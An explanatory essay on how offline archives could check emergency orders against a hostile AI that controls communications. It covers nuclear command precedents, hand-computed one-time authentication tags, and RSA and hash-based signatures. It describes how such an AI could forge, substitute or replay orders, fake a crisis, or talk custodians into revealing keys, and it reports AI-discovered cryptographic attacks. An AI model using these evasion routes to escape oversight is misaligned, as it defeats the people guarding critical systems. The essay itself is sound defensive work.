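A former aide has said that Clinton lost the card. Shelton thinks the president never had it and assumed that the aide did. Either way, Shelton says, the United States could not have launched a missile without those codes. A capability that was supposed to be constant had lapsed without any forgery, because two officials were too polite to interrupt a meeting. Officials who check the card now have to wait until they see it themselves.

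A shorter lapse occurred in 1981, when a gunman shot President Reagan. The aide with the emergency briefcase was separated from him, and hospital staff removed Reagan's clothes along with the card. It turned up in a plastic bag, according to Smithsonian Magazine, or in a hospital bin, according to Knight-Boyle, who also repeats a rumour that President Carter once sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit.

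Shelton's staff replaced the missing codes within minutes. Missile unlock codes take longer to replace because people have to carry new codes and equipment to every site. Blair and colleagues say this often takes a full day at a missile base, while a submarine may need days or weeks just to return to port. Replacing an archive's sealed cards would be more like replacing a submarine's codes, since nobody could safely do it over a network. Someone would have to inspect the cards regularly at both ends, and not accept a busy official's assurance instead.

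Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the secret unlock code for Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based type, was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. This unlock code is separate from the sealed codes that authenticate an order. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Commonplace Facts (2020) gives more of the reply, in which the Air Force describes enabling and launching as separate steps and says that the codes are not stored in the launch control centres.

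Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual has the code switches set to zeros "under normal conditions", and Blair says the launch checklist contained no step for changing them. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, records that in 1977 the command removed the unlock code from the launch centres and arranged to send it in the Emergency Action Message instead. The command wanted to let one officer sleep on duty, which meant relaxing the two-person rule, though Blair says crews had already been napping on duty for a long time.

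Anderson notes that others say the zeros were only the use control code, one of several codes involved. That would make Blair's story less alarming but would not contradict it. The phrase "under normal conditions" is also open to argument, because it might not cover a launch. Still, the official history states plainly that the code was in the launch centres before 1977, and the Air Force's description fits the arrangement after that date, so Blair's account seems better supported. Whatever the digits were, a lock does not restrain people who already have its code. Custodians who kept a safe's combination in the next room would be making the same mistake.

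### Crews cannot judge why an order was given

Knight-Boyle finds that once an order leaves the command centre, missile officers in their bunkers have "effectively no context" for it. They do not know why the president gave it or whether an attack is under way, so they cannot judge whether it is lawful. They must trust that more senior officers asked the right questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the US nuclear command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning, he would have asked what was happening. He would have asked before anyone sent the codes, and a missile crew could not tell from the codes whether anyone had done so.

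This seems to conflict with Lyman's fourth check, that an order should make sense in context. The check was probably modest. Officers on a submarine might know whether tension had been rising, even if they could not tell whether a war was justified. Blair says that if a launch order came without an earlier increase in alert level, submarines would surface to confirm it.

Custodians would be at least as badly informed as a missile crew. An AI that controlled the news and the telephones could fake a convincing crisis to match a forged order, so a match between an order and the news would be weak evidence that the order was genuine. If custodians wanted to confirm a surprising order, as submarine crews would, they would have to send a person.

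### What an archive could borrow

The physical arrangements would need little change for recovery archives. Sealed cards in a box with two locks work without electricity, and custodians could check a code with a pencil. A second safe could hold something essential for reconnection, such as the only compatible cables or the keys to the equipment room, and its combination could depend on a value that a different organization makes and delivers. An order to open the archive would then contain only the value from the sealed card, while an order to reconnect it would need both values.

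Nuclear forces already limit some orders in a comparable way. Blair and colleagues describe a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets, and a universal code, which releases everything. A president who expected to lose contact might send the universal code early, and crews could then launch further strikes without new presidential authentication until someone replaced the codes. An archive should probably have no universal code. Custodians who received one with a genuine order to open the archive could also reconnect it, and so could anyone who later deceived or threatened them.

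Much of the nuclear procedure is built for speed. Land-based missiles can launch within about two minutes of an order and submarine missiles within about 15, so the Navy would not accept a longer message or an extra delay. In recollections published by the National Park Service, Blair says a crew could decode an order, open the safe, and arm, target and fire the missiles in 60 seconds. Archive custodians with several days to act could use longer codes than a missile crew can manage. They could also have a second pair of people repeat the whole check the next morning without knowing the first pair's answer. A repeat check like this might have caught the mistakes at Minot.

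The harder difference is that custodians might wait 30 years for an order, by which time everyone who had set up the procedure would have retired. Missile crews train in simulators every month, and Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that the US nuclear command requires yearly results from tests of the whole chain, from sending the message to releasing the weapon. Without practice, locks seize up and people forget which card belongs to which order. Regular rehearsals with practice cards would help, but a small archive could hardly match the military's full-time instructors, constant vetting and spare crews. Even with those, the military mislaid a president's card for months, so an archive should have a procedure simple enough for a newcomer to follow from printed instructions.

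An archive that copied the submarines' second safe would also need someone outside to survive and send the combination. Britain avoids this by giving its submarine officers the means to fire without that help, along with a letter from the prime minister.

Sealed cards also share a weakness with spoken passphrases, because the value on the card has no connection to the words of the order. Public accounts do not explain how, or whether, the US system ties the two together. An archive with only two or three possible orders could use a separate card for each. Orders that named a site, a date and a list of equipment would have too many combinations to print cards in advance, so the sender would have to calculate the code from the words of the order.

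## How can a code worked out by hand show that an order has not been altered?

A code can show that an order has not been altered if its value depends on both the order and a secret. One such code is an authentication tag, which the sender and the custodians can each work out on paper from the order's number and a sealed key, using one multiplication and one addition. More computing power does not improve an AI's chances of forging a tag.

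### Why a codeword or a cipher is not enough

An AI that intercepts a plain codeword, such as a spoken passphrase or a value on a sealed card, can attach it to a different order.

Encrypting an order does not show that it is unaltered, even with a one-time pad, which hides a message perfectly. Naor and Pinkas (1997), in *Visual Authentication and Identification*, warn that a one-time pad used in the obvious way does not authenticate anything. Suppose order 3156 in a printed codebook means "open archive 4" and order 3160 means "reconnect archive 4". The sender adds the secret pad 2204 to 3156 digit by digit, without carrying, and transmits 5350. If the AI guesses which order was sent, it can add the digit-by-digit difference between the two orders, 0014, to the message and send 5364 instead. The custodians subtract the pad and read 3160, "reconnect archive 4".

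Some codes make it hard to invent an order but easy to alter a genuine one. In an example from *Nuclear Command and Control*, a genuine instruction is a three-digit number that leaves a secret remainder, say 12, when divided by 337. Even numbers mean "attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "attack China". A forger who has seen no messages has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid one. But a forger who intercepts the genuine instruction 012 can add 337 to get 349, which leaves the same remainder but is odd, so the target changes from Russia to China. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, calls inventing a message impersonation and replacing a genuine one substitution. An AI that controls the channel can choose whichever is easier, so an archive's code has to resist both.

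### Working out a tag

*Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) describes a code that can be worked out by hand and shows whether a message has been altered. In its example, a casino manager under-reports the slot machine takings to the owner. To prevent this, each machine prints the day's takings with an authentication tag computed from the takings and a secret key. The manager can read the takings and alter the printout, but cannot work out the right tag for a false figure without the key. The problem came from Simmons, who worked at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and wanted to monitor the production of certain materials for arms control.

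Apart from a change of sign, their formula is:

t = a·m + b (mod p)

Here m is the order's number in the codebook, a and b are the two halves of the sealed key, t is the tag, and p is a prime number. "Mod p" means dividing by p and keeping only the remainder. With p = 10007, the codebook can list 10,007 orders, numbered from 0 to 10006. Neither p nor the codebook has to be secret.

Suppose the sealed key is a = 4821 and b = 7390, and the authority wants to send order 3156. The calculation has three steps:

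1. Multiply a by m: 4821 × 3156 = 15,215,076.
2. Add b: 15,215,076 + 7390 = 15,222,466.
3. Divide by 10007 and keep the remainder: 10007 goes in 1,521 times, which makes 15,220,647 and leaves 1819.

The authority sends "3156 1819". The custodians look up order 3156, unseal the key, do the same calculation and compare their answer with 1819. If the AI had changed the order to 3160, they would get 1089 instead and reject the order.

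The division has a shortcut because 10,000 is 7 less than 10007. For 15,222,466, subtracting seven times the leading digits (1522) from the last four (2466) gives 2466 − 7 × 1522 = −8188. Adding 10007 gives 1819 again. An arithmetic mistake at either end looks the same as a forgery, so two people at each end should work separately and compare answers, perhaps with one using long division and the other the shortcut.

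### Why computing power does not help a forger

Suppose the AI has intercepted order 3156 with its tag 1819 and is trying to work out the tag for order 3160. It has the formula, the codebook and p, but not a or b. For every value of a from 0 to 10006, exactly one value of b fits the intercepted order and tag. The table shows four of these 10,007 possible keys, including the real one.

| If a were | b would have to be | The tag for order 3160 would be |
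|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1819 | 1819 |
| 1 | 8670 | 1823 |
| 2 | 5514 | 1827 |
| 4821 | 7390 | 1089 |

If the authority chose a and b at random, all 10,007 keys are equally likely, and each gives a different tag for order 3160. The two orders are 4 apart, so their tags differ by 4a. Two values of a could give the same tag only if 4 times the difference between them were a multiple of 10,007. This is impossible because 10,007 is prime and divides neither 4 nor any difference smaller than itself. Each possible tag is therefore right for exactly one key, and the AI has a 1 in 10,007 chance of choosing the right one. The same argument applies to any other false order, with a different number in place of the 4. An AI that has seen no order has the same chance, because the random b makes every tag equally likely.

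An attacker with a faster computer could fill in the whole table but still couldn't tell which key was real. In *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*, Wegman and Carter (1981) describe their method as secure even against an enemy with "infinite computer resources", apart from the small chance of a lucky guess. Their method extends this protection to long messages with much shorter keys than earlier methods needed. Digital signatures lack this guarantee because they depend on certain calculations being too hard for the attacker.

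The proof needs p to be prime. Using 10,000 would make the remainder easy to find, because it would be the last four digits, but it would also give the AI a 1 in 2 chance of forging a tag. The AI could add 5000 to the order number, changing 3156 to 8156, and the tag would stay the same if a were even and change by exactly 5000 if a were odd. The proof also needs a random key. An official who chose a birthday would make some keys much more likely than others. Ten-sided dice avoid this if the official throws again whenever a number comes out above 10006.

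### One key for one order

If the authority uses the same key for two different orders, the AI can work out the key. Suppose it has seen order 3156 with tag 1819 and order 3160 with tag 1089. The order numbers differ by 4, so the difference between the tags, −730, must equal 4a (mod 10007). Adding 10007 gives 9277, which is not divisible by 4, so the AI adds 10007 again to get 19,284 and divides by 4 to find that a is 4821. It then finds b from either tag and can compute a valid tag for any order in the codebook.

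An AI could trick the authority into making this mistake. Suppose the authority sends an order to open archive 4, and the AI blocks it. After a day without a reply, the authority decides to open archive 5 instead and tags the new order with the same key, thinking it is still unused. The AI now has two tags made with that key, while the custodians have seen neither and will still accept the key. The sender should therefore cross out a key as soon as an order using it goes out, whether or not anyone seems to have received the order. Repeating the same order with the same tag is safe because it gives the AI no new information.

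Half of the key can be reused. *Stronger Security Bounds for Wegman-Carter-Shoup Authenticators* analyses computer systems that keep one part of the key and combine it with a fresh secret number for each message. In the hand-worked version, a would stay the same and every order would get a new b, so fifty orders would need 51 secret numbers instead of 100. *A lower bound on the probability of deception in multiple authentication* (1991) proves that no code can give the same protection with less key.

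An archive will probably receive very few orders in its lifetime, so it gains little by using less key material. If someone used the same value of b twice, the AI would learn a and could then alter every later order it intercepted. Using a fresh pair of numbers for each order limits the damage to a single key.

### How much key a given level of security needs

No other formula could provide more security with a key this size. Simmons proved that if there are K possible keys, a forger using the best strategy always has at least a 1 in √K chance of success. He credits Gilbert and colleagues with finding this bound first, under slightly narrower conditions. The example has 10007 × 10007 keys, or about 100 million, so the lowest possible chance is 1 in 10007, which is exactly what the formula achieves.

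The bound arises because every tag gives away something about the key. To make impersonation hard, there must be many possible tags, so that a blind guess usually fails. But the more possible tags there are, the more keys the AI can rule out once it has seen a genuine one. To make substitution hard, many keys must still be possible after that. Johansson, in lecture slides from Lund University, combines the two requirements by multiplication:

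chance of impersonation × chance of substitution ≥ 1/K

At least one of the two chances must therefore be 1 in √K or higher. In the example, one genuine order cuts the possible keys from about 100 million to 10,007, and both chances are 1 in 10,007.

As a rule of thumb, the key needs two digits for each tenfold reduction in the AI's chance of forging an order. A one in a million chance requires a key of at least 12 digits, and one in a billion requires 18. Either key fits easily on a card. According to Simmons, a code can meet the bound only if every key is equally likely, which is another reason to choose keys with dice.

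### Repeated guesses

A single guess has only one chance in 10,007 of being right, but the AI may make many guesses. Each rejected guess rules out one possible key, so 100 different guesses have about a 1 per cent chance of including the right tag, and 5,000 have about a 50 per cent chance. Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes a chip for garage doors that should offer 531,441 codes, but manufacturers often misread its data sheet and use it in a way that allows only 4,096. The chip never stops accepting guesses, so a thief can try every code.

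A second tag, worked out with an independent key, makes guessing much harder. Suppose the second key is a = 963 and b = 5508. The second tag for order 3156 is then 2608, and the authority sends "3156 1819 2608". The AI's chance of guessing both tags is now about 1 in 100 million. Each end must do one more multiplication, which takes a few minutes.

Custodians must not reveal which of the two tags was wrong, so the only safe answer to a bad order is "rejected" or silence. If they did reveal it, the AI could try values for the first tag until they stopped objecting to it, then start on the second. That would take at most 20,014 attempts instead of 100 million.

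Another way to stop repeated guesses is to cancel a key after, say, three wrong tags. But the AI could then lock out the real sender by sending three random tags, because the custodians would refuse a genuine order that used the cancelled key. If they had 50 keys, 150 junk messages would cancel all of them. This would be worse than blocking the network, because the custodians would also have to turn away a courier who arrived on foot with a genuine order.

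A better approach is to use enough tags that custodians never need to cancel a key, and to limit how fast they check messages. If they checked one message every ten minutes, day and night, they would check 52,560 a year. Even if all of these were guesses at the same key, the AI would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of success against two tags, and about 1 in 19 million against three. Junk messages could still delay a genuine order by filling the queue, so custodians should check hand-delivered messages first.

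### Old orders sent again

A tag shows that an order is genuine but not that it is new. Anderson describes devices, on sale from about 1995, that recorded the radio signal a driver used to lock a car and replayed it to unlock the car after the driver left. Manufacturers responded by using separate signals for locking and unlocking, but a thief who waited nearby could record the unlocking signal too.

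Using each key only once prevents the simplest kind of replay. When custodians accept an order, they cross out its key, and the same message will not work again. Each archive should have its own keys, because if two archives held copies of the same key, the AI could record an order at one and replay it at the other.

Numbering the keys lets the custodians reject an old order that arrives after a newer one. Suppose the AI holds back an order sent under key 5, and the authority then changes its mind and sends a different order under key 6. When the custodians accept the order under key 6, they also cross out keys 1 to 5, so the AI can no longer use the old order.

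If the AI blocks the order under key 6 as well, the custodians have no way of knowing that the one under key 5 is out of date. A date helps here, but the tag has to cover it, or the AI could change it. The authority can do this with a third secret number, c:

t = a·m + c·d + b (mod p)

Suppose c is 2650 and the authority sends order 3156 on day 214 of the year, so d is 214. The tag is then 8527. If the AI changes the date to day 215 without knowing c, its chance of guessing the new tag is still 1 in 10007. If orders expire after three days, the AI can delay an order by at most three days. The custodians have to keep track of the date on a paper calendar, because the AI could change a networked clock.

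If custodians can send messages as well as receive them, they can rule out recordings with a fresh challenge, as CallShield does, but without relying on a telephone to compute the answer. They roll dice to get a number and send it to the authority, which uses it in place of d. The AI can relay the challenge and the answer, but this does no harm because the tag also covers the order.

The AI could also send the authority a false challenge in the custodians' name. If the authority answered both the false challenge and the real one with the same key, the AI could combine the two answers to find c. The authority should therefore answer only one challenge with each key and move to a new key if the custodians reject the answer. The AI could use up keys by sending more false challenges, so the archive needs plenty of spares.

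### Checking without a trusted computer

Custodians who check a tag by hand have to trust only the printed key and their own arithmetic. A computer could instantly check a much longer tag, or a digital signature, but a compromised computer could display "valid" beside any order the AI forged. As *Visual document authentication using human-recognizable watermarks* points out, trusting a digital signature means trusting the computer that produced or checked it.

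The sender has to be equally careful. An official who types a and b into a phone's calculator might reveal the key to the AI before sending the order. An old pocket calculator with no radio would probably be safe.

Hand calculation works best for short orders that are already in the codebook. If the codebook has no entry for "open archive 4 but leave the pump controllers sealed", the authority cannot send that order as a single number. It could spell the order out in several four-digit groups, but each extra group would need another secret number and another multiplication.

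Naor and Pinkas propose a method that uses eyesight instead of arithmetic. The custodian holds a secret transparency printed with a random pattern of black and clear dots. The sender transmits a second pattern, which also looks random by itself. The custodian prints it and lays the transparency on top to reveal the message. Each point of the picture is a square of four dots, two of them black in each pattern. If the black dots coincide, the square stays half clear and counts as white. If they fall in different places, it is all black.

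This simple version has the same flaw as the one-time pad. An AI that knows the picture can turn a white point black, or a black point white, by swapping the black and clear dots in that square of the transmitted pattern. To prevent this, Naor and Pinkas divide the sheet into several areas. Some areas, known only to the sender and the custodian, show the message, and the rest must appear completely black. To change the message unnoticed, the AI has to alter every message area and leave every black area alone. With k areas, its chance of guessing which ones show the message is at most 1 in (2^k − 1), however powerful its computers are. Ten areas reduce the chance to 1 in 1,023, and 14 reduce it to 1 in 16,383, which is slightly better protection than a single hand-worked tag gives.

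The proof assumes that custodians can spot a white speck in a black area and notice if many of the squares are malformed. Naor and Pinkas leave the checking of such assumptions to experiments. They also assume that no hidden camera sees the transparency and that the picture does not change once the transparency is on it. Printing the picture is safer than showing it on a screen, where it could change. The printer can be an ordinary one, because it handles only the pattern that the AI could have altered anyway.

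A larger drawback for an archive is that the sender needs a trusted machine to make the pattern. Naor and Pinkas imagined a smartcard sending a message to its owner through a shop's untrusted terminal. They left open how a person could authenticate an outgoing message without a two-way exchange. The hand-worked tag does this for short orders, so it suits the order itself better. If the authority still had a clean offline computer, the transparency could be used to authenticate something that does not fit in a codebook, such as a diagram of which cables to leave unplugged.

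## Would the codes survive an AI that is better than people at breaking them?

The one-time tag would survive, because its security proof holds even if the forger has unlimited computing power. Digital signatures might not, because they rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and by December 2026 AI had found faster attacks on several problems of this kind. No published attack breaks the newest signature standards, but an archive that may wait thirty years should not depend on a signature alone.

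### What a signature offers that a tag does not

The sender and the archive must share a secret to use a tag, so anyone who copies an archive's sealed keys unnoticed can forge orders to it. Signatures avoid this because neither a thief nor a dishonest custodian can sign anything with the public key. One public key can also serve every archive and many orders, while each tag uses up a key.

RSA, a scheme that dates from 1977, shows how this is possible. Suppose the issuing authority picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. Its private key is 7. It can work this out because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). The authority and the custodians then do one calculation each:

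1. To sign order 4, the authority multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
2. To check it, the custodians multiply three 16s together to get 4096, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 4. This matches the order.

To get the private key, a forger would have to discover that 33 is 3 × 11. That is easy, but the usual RSA key today has 617 digits. Real systems also scramble and pad the order before signing it, because otherwise a forger can choose a signature first and then calculate which order it fits. For example, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33, so 5 is a valid signature for order 26 even though nobody used the private key.

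*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) explains that a signature's security depends on the assumption that nobody can compute the private key from the public one. Nobody has proved this for any signature scheme, and experts have misjudged similar assumptions before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the example of SIKE, an encryption scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard when it turned out that a laptop could break it in an hour.

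### What AI had broken by December 2026

HAWK was a candidate for a NIST standard in post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to withstand quantum computers) and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one by July 2026, after about 60 hours of work costing roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped manage the project. One of the model's agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

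The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

Anthropic's other main result, at a similar cost, concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key. The common version scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still impractical because it requires the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. The model took about a week to find it, although its first responses were that there was nothing to find, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it worked. A hostile AI would not submit its discoveries for checking, so custodians might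 learn that a scheme was broken only after accepting a forged order.

The Hacker News (2026) reports on a benchmark of 191 codebreaking tasks. Five AI models each broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength schemes in the harder tier.

Progress against RSA has come mainly from faster computing. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. AI coding agents helped Lu adapt a known method to graphics chips, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The calculation took about two weeks and used about $414,000 worth of computing. Later that month, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A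 Few People”* (2026).

Keys normally have 2,048 bits, and the work needed to break one grows steeply with its length. By the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about four billion times as many operations as factoring a 1,024-bit one.

People also found a way to forge some RSA signatures without factoring. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key without AI, using the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core. The attack works only if the key's owner first processes an enormous number of unpadded values chosen by the attacker. An authority that signs a few padded orders on an offline machine would not give an AI that opportunity.

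Some recent results overturn assumptions without yet breaking any code. In October 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method amounts to trying every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

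On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the improvement appears only at sizes much larger than the standards use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of prominent cryptographers, finds in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, but it expects the attack to improve. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the result reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of structure.

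On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). As of 4 December, the government had not said which schemes were affected, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods.

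The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. No published attack breaks full ten-round AES, 2,048-bit RSA or the post-quantum standards. But RSA could be among the unnamed schemes, and a large enough quantum computer would break it anyway, so a new archive should not rely on it.

### Signatures made from hashes

One family of signatures avoids both factoring and lattices. It needs only a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but finding a text that matches a given fingerprint should be impossible except by guessing. In November 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the fingerprint of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper as proof of having seen it. Less than an hour later, someone else posted the title, and anyone could confirm that it matched. A hash therefore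 hides only what is too hard to guess or obtain, so signature schemes apply it to long random numbers.

Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist, published the simplest scheme in 1979. To use it for the codebook of 10,007 orders, the authority would write each order number as 14 binary digits. For each position it would make two random secrets, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, and give the custodians the fingerprints of all 28. To sign order 3156, which is 00110001010100 in binary, the authority would reveal the 14 secrets for those digits, and the custodians would hash each one and compare the result with the fingerprints on their list.

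To change the order to 3160, the AI has to alter two digits, so it needs two secrets that the authority has not revealed and must work them out from their fingerprints alone.

The authority must never use the same 28 secrets for a second order. Suppose it signs 3156 and later 3160. In binary, these orders end in 0100 and 1000, so the AI now has both secrets for the first two of those four positions. It can combine the revealed secrets to sign 3152, which ends in 0000, or 3164, which ends in 1100.

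Lamport's scheme suits an archive quite well because the archive will receive few orders. The authority needs no computer during the emergency, since it only copies 14 secrets from a printed sheet. If each secret has 64 characters, the signature has 896. At 100 characters a minute, a Morse operator could send it in nine minutes. Including the day of the year would take nine more pairs of secrets. The custodians do need a trusted computer, but the hashing program is short enough to print and type into an old machine.

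Organizations that sign thousands of software updates need something more compact. Robert Winternitz suggested hashing each secret repeatedly and revealing a point partway along the chain, so one secret can stand for a larger digit. An added check number stops a forger from moving further along the chain. Ralph Merkle showed how to combine many one-time public keys by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. With 1,024 keys, this takes ten rounds. The custodians store the final fingerprint, and each signature includes the ten others they need to recalculate it.

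NIST approved two schemes of this type, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. They are stateful, meaning the signer must record which one-time keys it has used. If the signing computer fails and staff restore it from last month's backup, the record will be missing the keys used since then, and the computer will reuse them. The AI can then combine the old and new signatures to forge others. An authority rebuilding its systems after a disaster could easily make this mistake. A paper sheet on which officials cross out used keys is safer.

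NIST published a newer standard, SLH-DSA, in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). SLH-DSA does not need such a record because it has so many keys that the signer can in effect choose one at random each time, and the keys that sign the messages themselves can safely be reused a few times. But its signatures are long. The shortest is 7,856 bytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send in Morse code if each byte took two characters. A courier could carry it on a few printed pages.

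Hash-based signatures still depend on an unproved assumption. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that a quantum computer would only reduce the number of guesses to its square root, from 2^256 to 2^128, which is still out of reach. A flaw in a particular hash function would be more dangerous. Mythos Preview has improved attacks on SHA-1, an old hash function, but by less than a factor of ten. Most other signature schemes hash the message first and would fail along with the hash function, so hash-based signatures assume about as little as any signature can.

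### Safeguards against an ever stronger AI

In their 2025 RAND paper on safeguards against superintelligence, Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly identify assumptions that a stronger AI might defeat and replace each with a firmer one. The AI they imagine can at first find stored keys and eventually invents new physics. Their defences range from offline keys, shielding and post-quantum algorithms to the one-time pad, whose security does not depend on any problem being hard to solve. They want each layer to require more time, computing or energy from the attacker and to make people more likely to notice the attack, though they do not promise perfect defence.

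Because an archive's orders are so short, it can start with the last step. But a one-time pad only hides a message, so the archive would instead use one-time tags, which authenticate it.

One published criticism of the paper is that human attackers have already defeated most of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. Attackers can talk people into opening a shielded room or giving away a key, and may not need much bandwidth to do harm. According to the same criticism, repeated security testing could take years, which may be too long if an AI is improving rapidly, and a country has far too many weapons, power plants and vehicles to protect in this way.

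These are strong objections to the hope of protecting a whole country, but most are weaker against a procedure for checking one short order. Stuxnet could cross the air gap because people carried files into the plant. Custodians who check a tag carry in only a few digits on paper, which no computer processes. The tag also doesn't need more testing as AI improves, although someone has to deliver the keys before the emergency.

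Checking a signature is riskier, because someone has to enter hundreds or thousands of characters into a computer, and a flaw in the checking program might let an attacker use a specially made signature to take control of the computer. To reduce this risk, the custodians could type the signature in from paper, on a computer used for nothing else. No proof protects either method if the AI persuades a custodian to read it the sealed key.

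### A signature, a tag or both

The table compares the three choices. "Both" means that the custodians reject an order unless its tag and its signature are both valid.

| | Signature | One-time tag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an AI forge an order after someone copies everything in the archive? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it forge one after breaking the signature scheme? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it forge one after someone copies all the authority's secrets? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
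| What do custodians need for the check? | A trusted computer | Pencil and paper | A trusted computer |

Requiring both the sealed keys and a signature protects against a theft or a mathematical discovery, but not against the two together. Suppose, using invented figures, that over thirty years there is a 5 per cent chance that someone copies the sealed keys unnoticed and a 20 per cent chance that the AI learns to break the signature scheme. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But requiring both also gives a genuine order more ways to fail. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the sealed keys are missing or unreadable and an independent 10 per cent chance that no trusted computer works, a genuine order will fail 14.5 per cent of the time.

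The two kinds of order could therefore have different requirements. An order to open an archive could need only a tag, because a false opening does limited damage and custodians can check the tag without electricity. An order to reconnect could need both a tag and a signature. The archive would already be open by then, so custodians could check the signature on one of its clean computers and would not need to keep a separate one working for thirty years. This arrangement is a suggestion and is not based on a working system.

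The archive will probably have to replace its signature scheme within thirty years, whichever one it uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends choosing the highest practical security level, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. An archive could follow this advice by requiring both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, and printing the public keys on sheets that inspectors can replace. However, MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that signature checks built into equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A spare computer that accepts only RSA-signed software could still depend on RSA when the custodians unpack it decades later.

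The custodians could also keep the public keys sealed. Public keys are safe to publish only while the signature scheme is unbroken, and an AI that has never seen the key or a signature has nothing to work from. The authority's own secrets need more protection, because a thief could use them to produce valid orders even if the scheme is unbroken. Keeping the tag keys and the signing key in different buildings, under different people, would at least mean that a thief needed more than one theft to forge a reconnection order.

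## How would codes and orders be carried by hand, and how would copying be noticed?

Couriers would deliver secret keys to the archive before a disaster and might carry the order itself during one. The keys need more protection, because anyone who copies them can forge orders. Copying leaves no mark on a page, and seals reveal it less reliably than most people suppose. Dividing each key between two packages is safer, because a copy of one part is useless on its own.

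### Delivering keys before a disaster

Washington and Moscow had to solve a similar problem for their emergency hotline, which encrypted messages with keys punched into paper tape. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link, each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through the other's embassy in its own capital. The United States, for instance, sent its tapes to Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington. The later *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept this delivery rule and required equipment that used each tape only once.

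An archive could do much the same by sending two custodians to collect the keys from the issuing authority, so that no unfamiliar courier would come to the archive in peacetime. This matters because an AI could send someone with "replacement keys" it had made itself. If the custodians put those in the safe, every order the AI sent later would have a valid tag.

If the custodians cannot travel, government courier services offer a reasonable model. The Department of Defense's *Defense Courier Operations (DCO)* (2011) requires two-person control only for nuclear command material. One courier can carry other material, but at least two are needed if some of it is carried by hand and some is in an aircraft's hold. Each item is listed under its own number. The courier gives it only to someone whose name and signature are already on file, after checking their photo identification and comparing signatures.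 Anyone who learns of a loss must report it immediately.

The State Department's *12 FAM 120 Courier Duties* (1994) requires a diplomatic courier to check each sealed pouch against a receipt before signing for it. The Department of the Interior's *Instructions to Courier* forbids leaving classified material in a hotel room unless a cleared person stays there, awake and watching it.

A complete set of receipts, known as a chain of custody, shows who had a package at all times. It helps investigators and probably discourages theft, but it cannot show whether any of those people copied the contents.

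### The Walker spy ring

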